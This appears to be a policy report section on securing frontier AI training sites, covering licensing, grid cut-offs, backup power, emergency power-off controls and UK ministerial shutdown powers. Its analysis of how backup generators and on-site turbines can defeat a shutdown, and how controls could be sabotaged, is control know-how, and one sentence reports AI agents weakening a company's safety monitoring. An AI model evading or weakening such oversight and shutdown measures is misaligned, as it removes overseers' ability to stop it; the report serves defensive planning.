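The law specified the results companies had to achieve and let them choose the methods. CISA could not reject a plan because it lacked a particular measure, such as a certain type of fence. This flexibility suited an industry with many kinds of plants, and it might also suit AI companies with different building designs. But it requires inspectors who can judge whether an unfamiliar arrangement works.

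Congress let the authority for the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards expire on 28 July 2023, when about 3,200 facilities were in the programme's high-risk tiers. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency immediately lost its power to require security plans, inspect sites and check new employees against the terrorist watch list, and could offer only voluntary help. The fences and cameras already installed remained. This is an argument for settling security when a site is built, since physical barriers stay in place if the regulator loses its powers. An AI site law with an expiry date could leave measures that depend on people, such as vetting and access logs, without legal backing.

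### Testing the comparison with AI

In England, the powers over the three kinds of site are divided as follows.

| Power | Nuclear power station | Major chemical site | Large data centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission to build | Minister | Council or minister | Council or minister |
| Separate approval of the hazard | ONR, through the site licence | Usually the council, advised by HSE and the Environment Agency | None for the computers |
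| Choice of attacker to plan for | Government | Usually the operator | Operator |
| Guards | Armed police | Operator's own | Operator's own |
| Inspection | ONR | HSE and the Environment Agency | Ofcom, if the Bill passes |
| Order to stop operating | ONR | HSE and the Environment Agency | Possibly a minister, if the Bill passes |

The third column can't simply copy the first, because the hazards differ in ways that affect the rules. A reactor's hazard stays with its fuel. Radiation from an accident weakens with distance, as does a cloud of chlorine, so regulators can draw a circle around the site and limit the number of people inside it. A stolen model can cause the same harm 5,000 km away as it can next door, so a rule that kept homes 2 km from a frontier training facility would not protect the public from the model.

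Open land around the campus still helps the guards, and neighbours face ordinary local dangers such as fuel fires. After the strikes on Amazon's sites in the Gulf, a government might also reasonably prefer not to build a likely military target beside a hospital. Planners should base these distances on the range of the equipment, the guards' response time or the effects of an explosion, rather than on a reactor accident.

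The rules on theft are a closer match. The NRC has a second design basis threat, covering theft, for sites that hold material usable in nuclear weapons, and the American chemical programme treated theft as a danger in its own right. In both cases the thief can take the hazard somewhere else. But a site that loses plutonium or chlorine has less of it afterwards, so inspectors can compare the stock with the records. Copying a model's weights leaves the originals in place, so inspectors would have to look for signs of copying in access logs, network traffic and the movement of drives.

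Companies also send models to other sites deliberately. A nuclear power station's fuel stays on a licensed site until the operator ships it under separate controls, but an AI company may train a model in one country and run copies in a dozen others. A licence for the training facility would not protect those copies. The law would need to cover every place that holds the weights of a sufficiently dangerous model, just as nuclear security rules cover fuel stores and transport as well as reactors. Some of these places would be buildings too small to attract attention at the planning stage.

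Another difference is how well regulators understand the danger. Inspectors can measure chlorine in tonnes, and engineers have decades of experience with leaks. A regulator who counted the chips at a data centre could work out only what the site can do. Experts also disagree about how dangerous frontier models are, so it is hard to say how much protection is proportionate.

### A site licence for frontier training

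Several features of these regimes could work for AI without any assumption about distance. The easiest to adopt is the specialist consultee, a body that councils consult on planning applications, as they consult HSE about chlorine. In Britain, the National Protective Security Authority could assess the perimeter and buildings, and the AI Security Institute, which Narayan says has more than 100 technical specialists, could advise on the computers. These bodies would need a way to refer disputed cases to ministers, since a council eager for investment might otherwise ignore their advice.

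A licence separate from planning permission would do more, because it would determine who could train frontier models at the site and under what protection. The planning decision would still determine whether the building was acceptable in that place. For the 1-gigawatt campus, a regulator might approve the layout before construction, inspect the shielding and cable routes before the builders covered them, and approve the guards and staff vetting before the first training run. The regulator could tighten the licence conditions as threats changed. A new tenant would need its own approval, and a standing right of entry would let inspectors return without negotiating each visit. Parliament would have to create this system, because neither planning law nor the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill does so.

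Parliament could license the landlord, the AI company or both. ONR licenses the company that runs a nuclear site, but on a leased data centre campus one company may control the gates while another controls the models. Licensing only the landlord would repeat the weakness in the Bill. Licensing both would work better, as long as the licences stated who was responsible for each door, network and employee.

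The AI industry would probably object most strongly to delay. Sizewell C's developers waited almost four years for a site licence after applying in June 2020, while New Carlisle's first buildings were running about 16 months after work began. This comparison exaggerates the likely delay for a data centre, which has no reactor to prove safe. ONR also said in 2022 that the Sizewell application had met almost all its requirements, and that the remaining obstacles were the company's ownership arrangements and its control of the land. But a new regulator with few experienced staff could easily take longer than 16 months over its first cases.

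Governments could shorten the wait for approval by borrowing from American nuclear law. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission can grant an early site permit, which lasts 10 to 20 years, before a company has chosen a reactor design. A government could similarly check a site's perimeter, access routes and room for guard posts, and approve it for frontier training before any AI company had signed a lease. When a developer applied, the regulator would only have to assess the buildings and the tenant. The UK could start with its five AI Growth Zones, which Clark and colleagues describe as able to support data centres of more than 500 MW.

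## Would cutting the grid connection stop a training facility?

A network company can cut a site's grid connection without the operator's help by opening a switch outside the fence. The computers would stop within seconds if the site had no power of its own. With full backup power they could run for days, and a site with its own power plant might not need the grid at all.

### The Texas "kill switch"

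Texas Senate Bill 6, a law of June 2025, lets utilities cut off data centres, a power that commentators often call a "kill switch". Its purpose was to share out blackouts more fairly. An energy company executive told Utility Dive that millions of households lost power during Winter Storm Uri in February 2021 while industrial sites nearby kept running. A committee of the Texas Legislature wrote that the bill would protect residents by "requiring large loads to share the load shed obligation". Load shedding means deliberately disconnecting customers to keep the grid from failing. In most of Texas, the grid operator, the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), orders it and local utilities carry it out.

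The part of the Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 6* (2025) that most resembles a kill switch applies to customers supplied directly from the high-voltage transmission network. Each utility must have a protocol for curtailing these customers during load shedding, and any equipment this requires must be in place before the customer is connected. Where feasible, the utility must also confer with the customer to coordinate the curtailment. The provision covers only loads connected after 31 December 2025 and exempts critical natural gas facilities and "critical load industrial customers", broadly those where a power cut would endanger people on the premises.

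The statute sets no size threshold for this duty, although Utility Dive gave one of 75 MW. In its note *Texas Legislature Adopts New Law Regarding Large Load Interconnection and Operation*, the law firm Butler Snow interprets the provision as covering every non-critical load connected at transmission voltage after the cut-off date.

The 75 MW threshold comes from a different section, on new or expanded connections, and the state's Public Utility Commission may lower it. Customers above the threshold must tell the utility about any backup generators that can meet at least half of the site's demand. When power runs short and ERCOT has used nearly all the reserves it can buy, it can have the utility order these customers to start their generators or draw less power. A data centre could therefore obey the order by switching to diesel and keep all its chips running.

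| Power in Texas | Sites covered | Trigger | What the site must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Load shedding | Transmission-voltage customers connected after 2025, with two exemptions | Load shedding across the grid | Accept disconnection or reduced supply |
| Backup order | Above 75 MW, with backup for at least half of demand | A shortage, before or during an energy emergency alert | Start generators or cut demand |
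| Co-location conditions | New large loads that share the site of an existing power plant | Events that the commission specifies | Cut demand, if the commission's conditions say so |
| Paid service | Volunteers of 75 MW or more | An expected emergency, with at least 24 hours' notice | Cut demand until the emergency ends |

Each of these powers depends on the state of the grid, not on what happens inside the building. If a model began to behave dangerously while electricity was plentiful, Senate Bill 6 would give ERCOT no reason to act. The legislature could add a second trigger, such as a request from an AI regulator, and use the same switches, but it has not done so.

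Because of the cut-off date, the new load-shedding duty probably doesn't cover at least the first buildings at OpenAI's Abilene campus, which were running before the end of 2025. They could still be disconnected, because ERCOT's *Power Operations Bulletin # 2038* (2026) gives its operators authority to shed load when part of the network exceeds its safe limits, and to direct the operation of circuit breakers. But older sites may lack the equipment and the agreed procedure to disconnect quickly.

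Officials have taken a while to turn the statute into working rules. The utility commission adopted standards for connecting large loads in September 2026, after dropping a non-refundable fee and extending deadlines (DiGangi, 2026, *Texas PUC adopts softened rules on data center interconnection*). ERCOT was still drafting rules that month for the backup orders and the co-location conditions (ERCOT, 2026, *Workshop to share proposed operational framework for implementing SB6-related Large Load curtailments*). The commission had already imposed conditions in at least one case, through a July order that requires an AI data centre to curtail rapidly in grid emergencies and could become a template for others (Wilden, 2026, *Texas approves AI data center co-location next to wind farm*).

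ERCOT plans to send these instructions through new software, the Large Load Curtailment Manager, which would forecast tight grid conditions and then instruct chosen categories of large load to reduce demand (Butler, 2026, *ERCOT Operations*). An AI regulator might find this channel useful because it reaches named sites rather than whole districts. But the response times suit a power shortage better than a theft. Customers have 30 minutes to reduce their demand in a separate voluntary scheme that the software is meant to include later.

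Texas has also begun to use grid access to get information. In August 2026 Governor Greg Abbott paused new data centre connections while the state audited ERCOT's queue of requests, which totalled 474 gigawatts. Projects that do not disclose their ownership, finances, water use and effect on the community could lose access to the grid (Patel, 2026, *Abbott Orders Full Audit of Texas Data Center Interconnection Queue*). The required disclosures do not include what the computers are for, though the state could presumably require that too.

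### Federal orders and Ireland's connection policy

Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act lets the US Energy Secretary order companies to generate, deliver or transmit power during a war or an emergency. Governments have mostly used it to keep power plants running. During a winter storm in January 2026, the Department of Energy used it to let ERCOT and other grid operators call on backup generators at data centres before cutting off other customers. ERCOT seems to expect more such orders, since its *New Market Facing Functionalities* (2026) lists "202C" among the later uses of its curtailment software. Like the Texas backup order, an order of this kind moves a data centre onto its own generators.

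Section 215A of the same Act might go further and allow an order to disconnect a data centre running an AI system that was attacking the grid. If the President declares a grid security emergency, for example because of a cyber attack on the grid, the Energy Secretary can order grid companies and users of critical electric infrastructure to take protective measures. No court has tested whether those measures could include disconnecting a data centre, and the section would not help with an AI that attacked something other than the grid.

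Ireland's grid connection policy can make data centres harder to switch off. Data centres used 22% of the country's metered electricity in 2024, and the energy regulator worried about shortages. Under the regulator's 2021 policy, network companies had to consider whether a data centre applying for a connection could generate its own power and reduce demand on request. A stricter policy from December 2025 requires new data centres to provide on-site or nearby generation or storage that matches their full demand and can supply the electricity market.

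This is sensible for the grid, because the data centre brings a power plant with it. But it also means that every large new site will have a second source of electricity when a government tries to shut it down in an incident. The Irish plants will at least take part in the market and receive instructions from the grid operator, so a government would already have a way to communicate with them. The government would still need legal authority to order a plant to stop because of the computers it was supplying.

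### When 1,500 MW left the grid

Large numbers of data centres have already disconnected from the grid by accident. On the evening of 10 July 2024, a surge protector failed on a 230-kilovolt line in the eastern United States. Automatic equipment repeatedly tried to restore the line, and each attempt made the voltage dip again. The voltage dipped six times in 82 seconds, never for longer than 66 milliseconds. The grid lost about 1,500 MW of demand, all of it from data centres.

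The *Incident Review* by the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes reliability standards for the grid, found that utilities had disconnected none of this load. The data centres' own equipment had switched them to backup power. Most of the loss, about 1,260 MW, came at the third dip, because equipment at many data centres counts disturbances and switches to backup after about three in a minute. Those data centres then stay on backup until someone reconnects them by hand, and in this case the load did not return for hours.

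From the grid's side, the event looked like a huge block of computers shutting down. But the batteries and generators were there to keep the computers running, and NERC's account does not indicate that they failed. The incident is the best available evidence that a data centre can lose grid power without its computers stopping.

It also shows why a sudden disconnection can be dangerous for everyone else on the grid. Power plants cannot reduce their output instantly, so when a large customer disconnects, supply exceeds demand and the grid's frequency rises. Voltage rises too, because less power is flowing through the lines. If either goes too high, it can damage equipment or trip power plants, and the fault can spread. In 2024 neither reached a dangerous level. The frequency rose from 60 to 60.047 hertz and took about four minutes to settle. Voltage peaked at 7% above normal, and operators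 had to switch off equipment that keeps it up.

A larger disconnection followed two years later, on 22 July 2026. A fault on one line in Ashburn, Virginia, led data centres drawing more than 3 gigawatts to leave the grid run by PJM, the operator for much of the eastern US. That was about 3% of PJM's demand, according to *3 GW Off PJM, Again*, a POWER Magazine commentary by the Amazon engineer Shalin Savalia. PJM reported no effect on reliability. Savalia writes that such an event counts as "a clean success" inside a data centre, because the computers keep working.

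A government that disconnected one 1-gigawatt campus would therefore probably not bring down a large grid. The risk would be greater on a smaller grid, at a time of low demand, or if the government cut off several campuses at once. In Texas, 1 gigawatt is 1.2% of record peak demand but a larger share on a mild night. NERC advises grid operators to agree with large customers on how fast they may connect or reconnect. If an incident allowed a few minutes, reducing the campus's load gradually would be safer than opening the main switch. The grid operator would need a warning in either case.

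### Rules for staying connected

Regulators have responded by requiring data centres to stay connected to the grid through brief disturbances, or "ride through" them. The Texas rule took effect on 1 August 2026 (ERCOT, *PUCT Report*, 2026). A large computing site must stay connected for at least 0.15 seconds even if the voltage falls below 35% of normal. The longest of the six dips in the 2024 event lasted less than half that time, so the rule would have required a site to ride through any one of them.

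A site that fails to comply must find the cause, then write and carry out a plan to fix it. If ERCOT decides that the failure has created an imminent risk to the grid, it can order the site to disconnect until the customer proves that it can comply. An AI regulator might well want a similar power, because the site stays disconnected by default and the operator must justify reconnecting. However, ERCOT's power responds to a site's electrical behaviour, and a disconnected site may run on its own generators. Sites that were operating by 14 November 2025 are exempt unless they later make a substantial change.

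Even for this purpose, the Texas Blockchain Council and others questioned whether a grid operator could impose such requirements on its end customers. A rule letting ERCOT disconnect a site because of an AI model's behaviour would face a much stronger version of the same objection, and would almost certainly need a new statute. ERCOT and the commission have asked for more authority over data centres after the governor told them to regulate data centres' use of the grid more closely, according to *Texas energy agencies want more authority over data centers* (Weber, 2026).

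In July 2026 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) ordered NERC to write national reliability standards for computing loads by the end of the year and to report on further needs by March 2027. NERC put revised drafts out for comment and a first ballot on 19 August, according to Henry and Quigley (2026), in *Texas RE Update*. One of NERC's draft papers recommends the Texas rule as a baseline, as Texas RE's *Large Load Risk* notes.

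The draft criteria for registration with NERC, as Savalia describes them, would cover sites that host at least 1 MW of computing and have 20 MW or more of connected load at a single high-voltage connection. That would include every known frontier training facility that takes its power from the grid, along with many ordinary data centres. NERC has also asked grid planners to collect the settings of each site's backup systems and the speed at which its load can fall and return. NERC is collecting this information to keep sites connected, but it would also be useful for planning an emergency shutdown.

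FERC has separately told grid operators to improve how they connect large customers. According to Utility Dive, it concluded in June that most of their rules were inadequate. Savalia adds that the reforms could include options for customers willing to reduce their demand. More sites may then have the equipment and contracts to do so on request, but agreeing to draw less power from the grid would not commit them to computing less.

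### Batteries, diesel and cooling

Suppose the network company cuts off the 1-gigawatt campus in England, and the campus has full backup. Batteries take over at once. NERC describes two common arrangements, one with large battery systems of 2 to 5 megawatts each and the other with small batteries of 3 to 4 kilowatts in the racks. A third design supplies power from a heavy spinning flywheel while a diesel engine starts.

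To run the whole campus for five minutes, the batteries would need to hold about 83 megawatt-hours (1,000 MW × 5/60 hours). Little training could be done in that time, but a thief could copy a two-terabyte model in under three minutes if the site had an outgoing connection of 100 gigabits per second and its network equipment also had backup power.

The diesel generators then start. Over 48 hours the campus would use 48 million kilowatt-hours, which would take about 13 million litres of diesel at 0.27 litres per kilowatt-hour. That is some 370 road tankers of 35,000 litres each. The campus would also need more than 330 generators of 3 MW. The fuel would weigh about 11,000 tonnes, more than four times the amount that brings a British site under the major accident rules. A planning authority would easily notice the generators and fuel storage on the drawings.

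With about 770 MW of IT power and the same round figure of 10^15 useful operations per second for each chip, the campus could perform roughly 9.6 × 10^25 operations in the two days before its fuel ran out. That is almost the 10^26 operations that *Certified Safe* proposed as the threshold for regulating a whole training run. Regular fuel deliveries would keep the campus running longer. An environmental permit might limit the running hours, but the 500 emergency hours in the Didcot permit would allow nearly three weeks of continuous operation.

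Loss of cooling can shorten these times. Chips in dense racks overheat quickly if the liquid stops moving, and then slow down or shut down to avoid damage. If an operator backed up only the racks, heat would stop the work before the batteries ran out. Operators who want the computers to keep running through a power cut therefore need backup power for the pumps as well, and soon afterwards for the chillers. A tank of cold water can keep the chips cool while the generators start.

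### How much backup training halls really have

Full backup power is common at ordinary cloud data centres, where an outage can take a hospital's or a bank's systems offline. Operators have less reason to pay for it in a hall used only for training, where a run can restart after an outage, and some of the newest sites leave much of it out. Microsoft said in November 2025 that the reliable local grid let its Atlanta AI data centre do without on-site generation and battery backup for the AI chips. The research firm SemiAnalysis reported earlier that year that Meta was building tent-like data halls with no diesel generators.

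If the utility disconnected a hall like these, the chips would stop almost immediately. Storage, network equipment and door controls might stay on, since they need far less power and operators have more reason to protect them.

Other large sites, such as New Carlisle, do have generators. A campus that trains models and also serves customers needs more backup power than a pure training site, though its operator could back up only the part that serves customers.

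There are no public industry-wide figures, so a government could not assume that cutting the grid connection would stop a particular campus, or that it would not. The Texas disclosure rule would give ERCOT some of this information for large new connections there, but the law keeps customer-specific information confidential. A planning authority could ask for the same facts before it approved a building, since it already considers generators and fuel tanks.

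### The gas turbines around Memphis

Some developers generate their main power supply on site, usually because the grid cannot deliver enough power soon enough. The best-known case is xAI, now part of SpaceXAI, which opened its first Colossus data centre in Memphis in 2024 and ran it partly on gas turbines. In spring 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center, a legal charity, counted 35 turbines there, which had a combined capacity of about 421 MW and no air permits.

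Local officials treated the turbines as temporary equipment, which they said could run for up to 364 days without a permit. The charity and the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, argued that federal clean air law required permits from the start, and that people in nearby neighbourhoods were breathing the pollution. In July 2025 the county health department granted a permit for 15 turbines totalling 247 MW.

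For Colossus 2, the company put turbines just across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, where the state also let it start running them without a permit by treating them as temporary. In January 2026 the federal Environmental Protection Agency stated in a new rule that portable turbines were not exempt from permits. In March, less than two years after the company began using temporary turbines, Mississippi's permit board approved 41 permanent ones with a capacity of about 1,200 MW. In April the NAACP sued over the turbines that had already been running.

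That plant would make a grid cut-off much less effective. The 41 turbines could supply about three quarters of the roughly 1,620 MW that Colossus 2 needs in total, if all of them ran at full output for this one site. The operator could then keep most of the chips working, or slow all of them down a little.

To stop the site, a government would also have to shut down the turbines or cut off their gas. A different company supplies the gas under different rules, and closing a pipeline valve could affect other customers. The air permit deals only with pollution, so it is not a quick substitute. At Colossus 2, the turbines and the computers are in different US states.

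Texas law has a similar gap. According to the American Public Power Association, a facility with no grid connection would generally fall outside ERCOT's connection process, though it might still have to register with the utility commission. The co-location section of Senate Bill 6 applies only to power plants that were already registered as stand-alone generators in September 2025, so a developer can avoid the review it requires by building a new plant alongside a data centre.

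Developers have a fair complaint about how long the review takes. ERCOT has 120 days to study a co-location arrangement, and the commission has another 60 to decide. Inside Climate News' *Texas Grid Operators and Regulators Iron Out New Rules for Data Centers* reports that lawyers for Crusoe, which is building the Abilene campus, argued that a 180-day delay would be unfair to projects that had already invested billions. A rule requiring on-site power plants to have an emergency shut-off would be cheaper to meet if it applied before the developer ordered the turbines.

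### What remains after the power goes off

Once every source of power has gone, the computing stops. If a model was acting dangerously only at that site, it stops. A training run stops too, but the company loses little of it. Meta reported 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training its Llama 3 model on about 16,000 chips, or roughly one every three hours. The system still spent more than 90% of its time on useful training. Interruptions are routine at this scale, so the company would already have a recent checkpoint.

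Checkpoints are stored on drives that keep their contents without power, so the company could resume training when the electricity returned, or sooner at another data centre. But an abrupt cut would erase whatever the chips held in working memory, which could include evidence of what the model was doing. Investigators might therefore prefer to isolate the network first if they had time.

Copies of the model elsewhere also keep running, whether the company is serving them to customers or a thief has taken them. A government could stop the company's own copies only with the company's cooperation or with authority over each site that runs them.

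Cutting the grid connection is more useful for keeping a site closed than for stopping it quickly. A network company can leave a switch open for weeks, by which time the batteries will be flat and the diesel will have run out unless suppliers keep delivering it. To continue the same training run at the same speed, the operator would then need hundreds of megawatts somewhere else, which few companies could find at short notice. A government that had lost confidence in an operator could use a long disconnection to hold up training while it investigated, provided that the site had no power plant of its own. To stop the chips within seconds, the government would need a switch between them and the backup supply.

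## What would an emergency shutdown need at the site itself?

An emergency shutdown needs a switch between the backup power supply and the chips. This is ordinary electrical equipment, and American fire safety rules already describe such a switch. The site also needs less abrupt ways to shut down, because cutting the power suddenly can destroy evidence.

### Four ways to stop

An operator can stop the computing job, isolate the network, cut power to the computing halls or secure the stored weights. The times below are rough estimates for a large campus.

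| Action | Speed | What it preserves | What it damages | Who can do it today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop the job | Seconds, or minutes to save progress first | Saved model, logs, hardware, other work on the site | Unsaved progress | The AI company's engineers |
| Isolate the network | Seconds with a prepared switch, longer by hand | Everything inside, including the contents of memory | Service to outside users, remote supervision | The AI company, often the landlord |
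| Remove power | Seconds for each hall | Saved files | Contents of memory, unsaved progress, sometimes hardware | Site staff, or firefighters in a fire |
| Secure the weights | Seconds to withdraw encryption keys, hours to collect drives | The weights, if a spare key survives | Access to the model | The AI company's security staff |

Engineers routinely stop jobs, such as training runs, through the scheduler, the program that assigns work to the chips. A training run can save a last checkpoint before it ends, and the rest of the campus keeps running. However, the command travels through software that an intruder or the model itself may have tampered with. OpenAI reported in October 2026 that its AI agents had weakened its safety monitoring in two cases, which is a good reason to keep some controls outside the software.

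Isolating the network means closing every path between the campus and the outside world. A thief with a fast connection may need less than three minutes to copy a model, so a technician who has to drive across the campus to unplug a cable will probably arrive too late. A switch that cuts power to the optical equipment where the cables enter is faster. Each entry point needs its own switch, and sites built for high availability have at least two entry points. The operator also has to close less obvious routes, such as a mobile data link that engineers use when the main connection fails. The computers keep running, so investigators can still examine their memory, but staff elsewhere can no longer see what is happening, so someone on the campus has to take over.

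Removing power stops the chips almost at once, but some power supplies and drives may fail when the electricity returns, and engineers could need days to restart thousands of racks. A careless restart can do more harm than the power cut. In May 2017 an engineer disconnected the power at a British Airways data centre near Heathrow, and the resulting failure disrupted travel for about 75,000 passengers. The airline's owner said the uncontrolled return of power did most of the damage.

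If a company encrypts its checkpoints and keeps the keys in a tamper-resistant device, it can make the stored weights unreadable in seconds by withdrawing the keys. This doesn't stop a model that's already running, because the chips hold a usable copy in memory. Without encryption, staff would have to lock the storage room or collect the drives. Destroying the last key would erase a model that may have cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train, so a reversible lock is the safer default.

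The right order of steps depends on the emergency. If someone is copying the weights, the operator should isolate the network before locking the stored copies. If a model is attacking other companies' computers, isolating the network ends that site's part in the attack, and engineers can then stop the job and study what happened. Cutting power makes the most sense when nobody can trust the software or when the operator refuses to act.

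*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes between stopping a component and stopping the process it is part of. It argues that switching off works if people can recognise the danger in time, trace it to equipment they can reach and interrupt it without creating a greater hazard. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) describes shutdown as fairly straightforward while AI systems remain inside data centres, and much harder once they have spread to personal computers. Both points favour isolating the network early, before anyone is sure a full shutdown is necessary.

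### The emergency power-off button

Article 645 of the US National Electrical Code, a model code that states and cities adopt into law, covers computer rooms. Section 645.10 requires an approved way to disconnect all the electronic equipment in the room or in a marked zone of it. In *NEC 645.10*, a building official who writes as jar546 explains that a similar control must cut off the room's dedicated cooling and ventilation and close the fire and smoke dampers. Operators often provide this as a large red button, called the emergency power-off (EPO).

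The button exists for fire and rescue. Lamendola points out in *National Electrical Code Top Ten Tips* that firefighters who shut off a building's main supply may still face live equipment in a computer room, because batteries or a generator have taken over. The code therefore also requires the button to disconnect batteries in the room from the equipment they supply. EC&M's *Understanding Requirements for IT Equipment* (2018) says the button must be readily accessible from the main exit, so that someone outside the room can cut the power. These features would also be useful in an AI emergency.

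But the button is not mandatory. EC&M's *Exploring Requirements for Information Technology Equipment* explains that Article 645 is optional. The article offers less strict wiring rules for rooms that meet certain conditions, including having the disconnect and a dedicated cooling system. A designer who follows the ordinary wiring rules can leave the button out, and jar546 writes that designers have done so for years. The current 2026 edition of the code keeps the article's intent but moves some key language and updates the cross-references. Many places still enforce older editions.

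Recent editions also make an exception for systems that must run continuously, for reasons that include national security and business continuity. Sites with such systems can omit the remote button if they have an approved procedure for removing power, qualified staff always available to meet firefighters, and suitable smoke detection and fire suppression. California's workplace safety rules are firmer, as *Section 2565.3* of the California Code of Regulations requires a means of disconnecting all the electronic equipment in such rooms, although it too has an exception.

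Operators dislike the button mainly because people press it by accident. A visitor may mistake it for a door release, and a single press causes the outage that the batteries and generators are meant to prevent. A hinged cover or a two-step control reduces this risk, and the code allows such protection.

The 2026 edition also changed the rules for a building's main supply. According to Electrical Contractor's *Modernizing the Code's Structure*, a remote control may operate the main disconnect but may not serve as the disconnect itself, so there must still be a switch at the equipment. A plaque beside it must show where to disconnect the building's other energy sources, which an emergency team would need to know on a campus with hundreds of generators.

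Britain's wiring standard, BS 7671, requires emergency switching where it may be necessary to remove an unexpected danger, but has no separate chapter on computer rooms. A British regulator that wanted a shutdown control in every training hall would have to specify it.

### What would have to be designed in

A fire button stops the cooling along with the computers, covers one room or zone at a time, and works only if someone at the door presses it. An AI shutdown control should instead leave the pumps, lights, cameras, door locks and fire systems running, so that coolant can carry away the remaining heat and guards can still secure the building. The racks therefore need their own circuits, with breakers placed after the point where the grid, battery and generator supplies meet. The control must also disconnect any batteries inside the racks, or the chips will keep running for several minutes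 after the hall appears to be off.

Operators of large sites usually control breakers through a computer network that monitors the whole building. An emergency control should instead have its own wires, running from a guarded room to the breakers. The designer must then decide what happens if someone cuts a wire. A shunt trip opens the breaker when the control sends a current, so a cut wire disables the control and leaves the hall running. An undervoltage release needs a steady current to keep the breaker closed, so a cut wire shuts down the hall. A saboteur could exploit the first design to keep a stolen or misused model running, or the second to interrupt training. An alarm on the control wires would help in either case.

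The halls should be able to shut down in sequence to avoid disturbing the grid. A campus with 20 halls of 50 MW each could switch one off every 30 seconds and finish in about ten minutes. The training run would probably halt as soon as the first hall lost power, because its chips work in step. Staff should not rely on this, though, since the software may be able to restart the run on the remaining chips.

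An emergency shutdown would need someone on site at all hours who knows the controls and may use them without waiting for permission from headquarters. The two people whom the SL5 draft requires in each Red Zone could do this job with training. Putting a physical lock on each breaker after a shutdown, as electricians already do during repairs, would stop anyone from restoring power before investigators agreed.

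A realistic shutdown drill interrupts valuable work, so the least disruptive time for one is after a hall is finished but before it starts training. After that, the operator could test one hall at a time during planned maintenance. It could also hold more frequent exercises in which staff receive a shutdown order, check that it is genuine and walk to the controls without using them.

In the Commons debate on the *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network/Information Systems) Bill* (Hansard, 2026), the Labour MP Melanie Ward argued that shutdown equipment would cost very little compared with the losses from major cyber attacks. For a new building she is probably right, since the halls need breakers anyway. But the owner of a finished campus would have to turn off each hall while electricians rewired it.

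### Who could order a shutdown?

An AI company can shut down its own computers. At a leased campus, the landlord may control the power and cables, but its contract with the tenant may restrict how it uses them. British firefighters can cut the power if necessary to fight a fire or protect people from it.

British ministers have a broader power under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004. If an emergency threatens serious damage to human welfare or national security, they can make temporary regulations that ban activities or take control of property. The regulations lapse seven days after ministers lay them before Parliament unless both Houses approve them. A minister might be able to use this Act to close a data centre, but would first have to make the regulations, and the Act does not ensure that the building already has suitable switches.

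Several MPs wanted a more specific power. In UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026), the Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed "last-resort powers" over data centres and AI systems, with sponsors from three parties and one independent. The campaign group ControlAI says in *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* that it worked with Sobel on the proposal. Neither his version nor a later one is law. The Bill left the Commons without Sobel's amendment, and in August the Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones proposed a longer version in the Lords, calling the powers a "vital safety net", according to ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*.

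Under the text that UK Parliament published in August, regulations could let the Secretary of State direct the shutdown of a data centre, or of an AI system deployed on a substantial scale. The minister would need reasonable grounds to believe three things:

- The security or operation of a relevant network or information system is compromised.
- The use or operation of an AI system caused the problem or contributed to it.
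- The problem creates a catastrophic risk, meaning a reasonable likelihood of large-scale disruption to essential services, significant damage to national security capabilities, or severe and large-scale harm to human life.

This high threshold leaves gaps. If human spies stole a dangerous model's weights without using AI, the theft would not meet the second condition. An alarming test result during training would not be enough either, because some system must already be compromised. Clement-Jones's version covers any AI system operating from a data centre, but Sobel's narrower version covered only those available to many people in the UK or to essential services, which would exclude a model still in training.

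The clause would also require operators to install whatever equipment they needed to obey an order, give the minister a secure communication channel and hold regular exercises. Before restarting after a shutdown, they would have to report on the incident and take steps to prevent another. Breaking these rules could mean up to two years in prison. The government would publish guidance on how planning and licensing authorities should use their powers to help operators comply, and those authorities would have to take it into account. A council could then ask to see the separate circuits and control room on the drawings, although any planning condition would still have to pass the usual tests.

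The minister would have to report to Parliament within seven days of giving an order and try to arrange a debate in both Houses. The High Court could confirm, change or cancel the requirements and order compensation, but the clause has no formula for the amount. Ward told MPs that any operator given an order could go straight to the High Court. But the clause links that right to enforcement action against operators suspected of breaking the rules, so a company that obeyed immediately might have no clear claim to compensation. The August text also refers to the wrong subsection here, an error its drafters could easily correct.

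According to written evidence published by the UK Parliament, the Bill lacks an adequate framework for safely shutting down compromised AI systems and does not require operators to share information about incidents with the AI Security Institute, whose specialists would be obvious advisers to a minister deciding whether to act. The government's amendment of 19 October is meant to help officials understand how AI security incidents happen and prevent repeats, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. More detailed regulations and a consultation would follow. None of the new powers Smith describes would by itself stop a data centre.

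In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the most expensive models to be able to shut them down fully, but the governor vetoed it. Ward also cited a June 2026 US export control directive on two Anthropic models, which she said was meant to keep anyone outside the country from using them. An order like this can cut off a model's users without shutting down the computers.

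*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes a much larger capability, an "Off Switch" consisting of the technical, legal and institutional means to halt frontier AI development worldwide on demand. It argues that governments should build this capability in advance, even if they disagree about whether they will ever need it. Shutdown controls at each site would be one part of it, but a government could also install them for emergencies at individual sites without supporting a global halt.

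### The risks of a shutdown control

A control that can stop a frontier training facility would interest anyone who wants to harm its owner. A rival state could do a great deal of damage by triggering it, without stealing files or launching a physical attack. The government should therefore send an authenticated order to people at the site, who then operate the controls by hand, rather than be able to open the breakers remotely. An attacker would have to deceive or bribe those people, or get past the guards.

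Requiring two people to agree makes both mistakes and sabotage less likely, but it takes time that a thief could use. The rule could depend on how much harm each action might do. One person could be allowed to isolate the network, since reconnecting it is easy. Cutting power could require two people with separate keys, one from operations and one from security. Destroying encryption keys could also require approval from senior staff.

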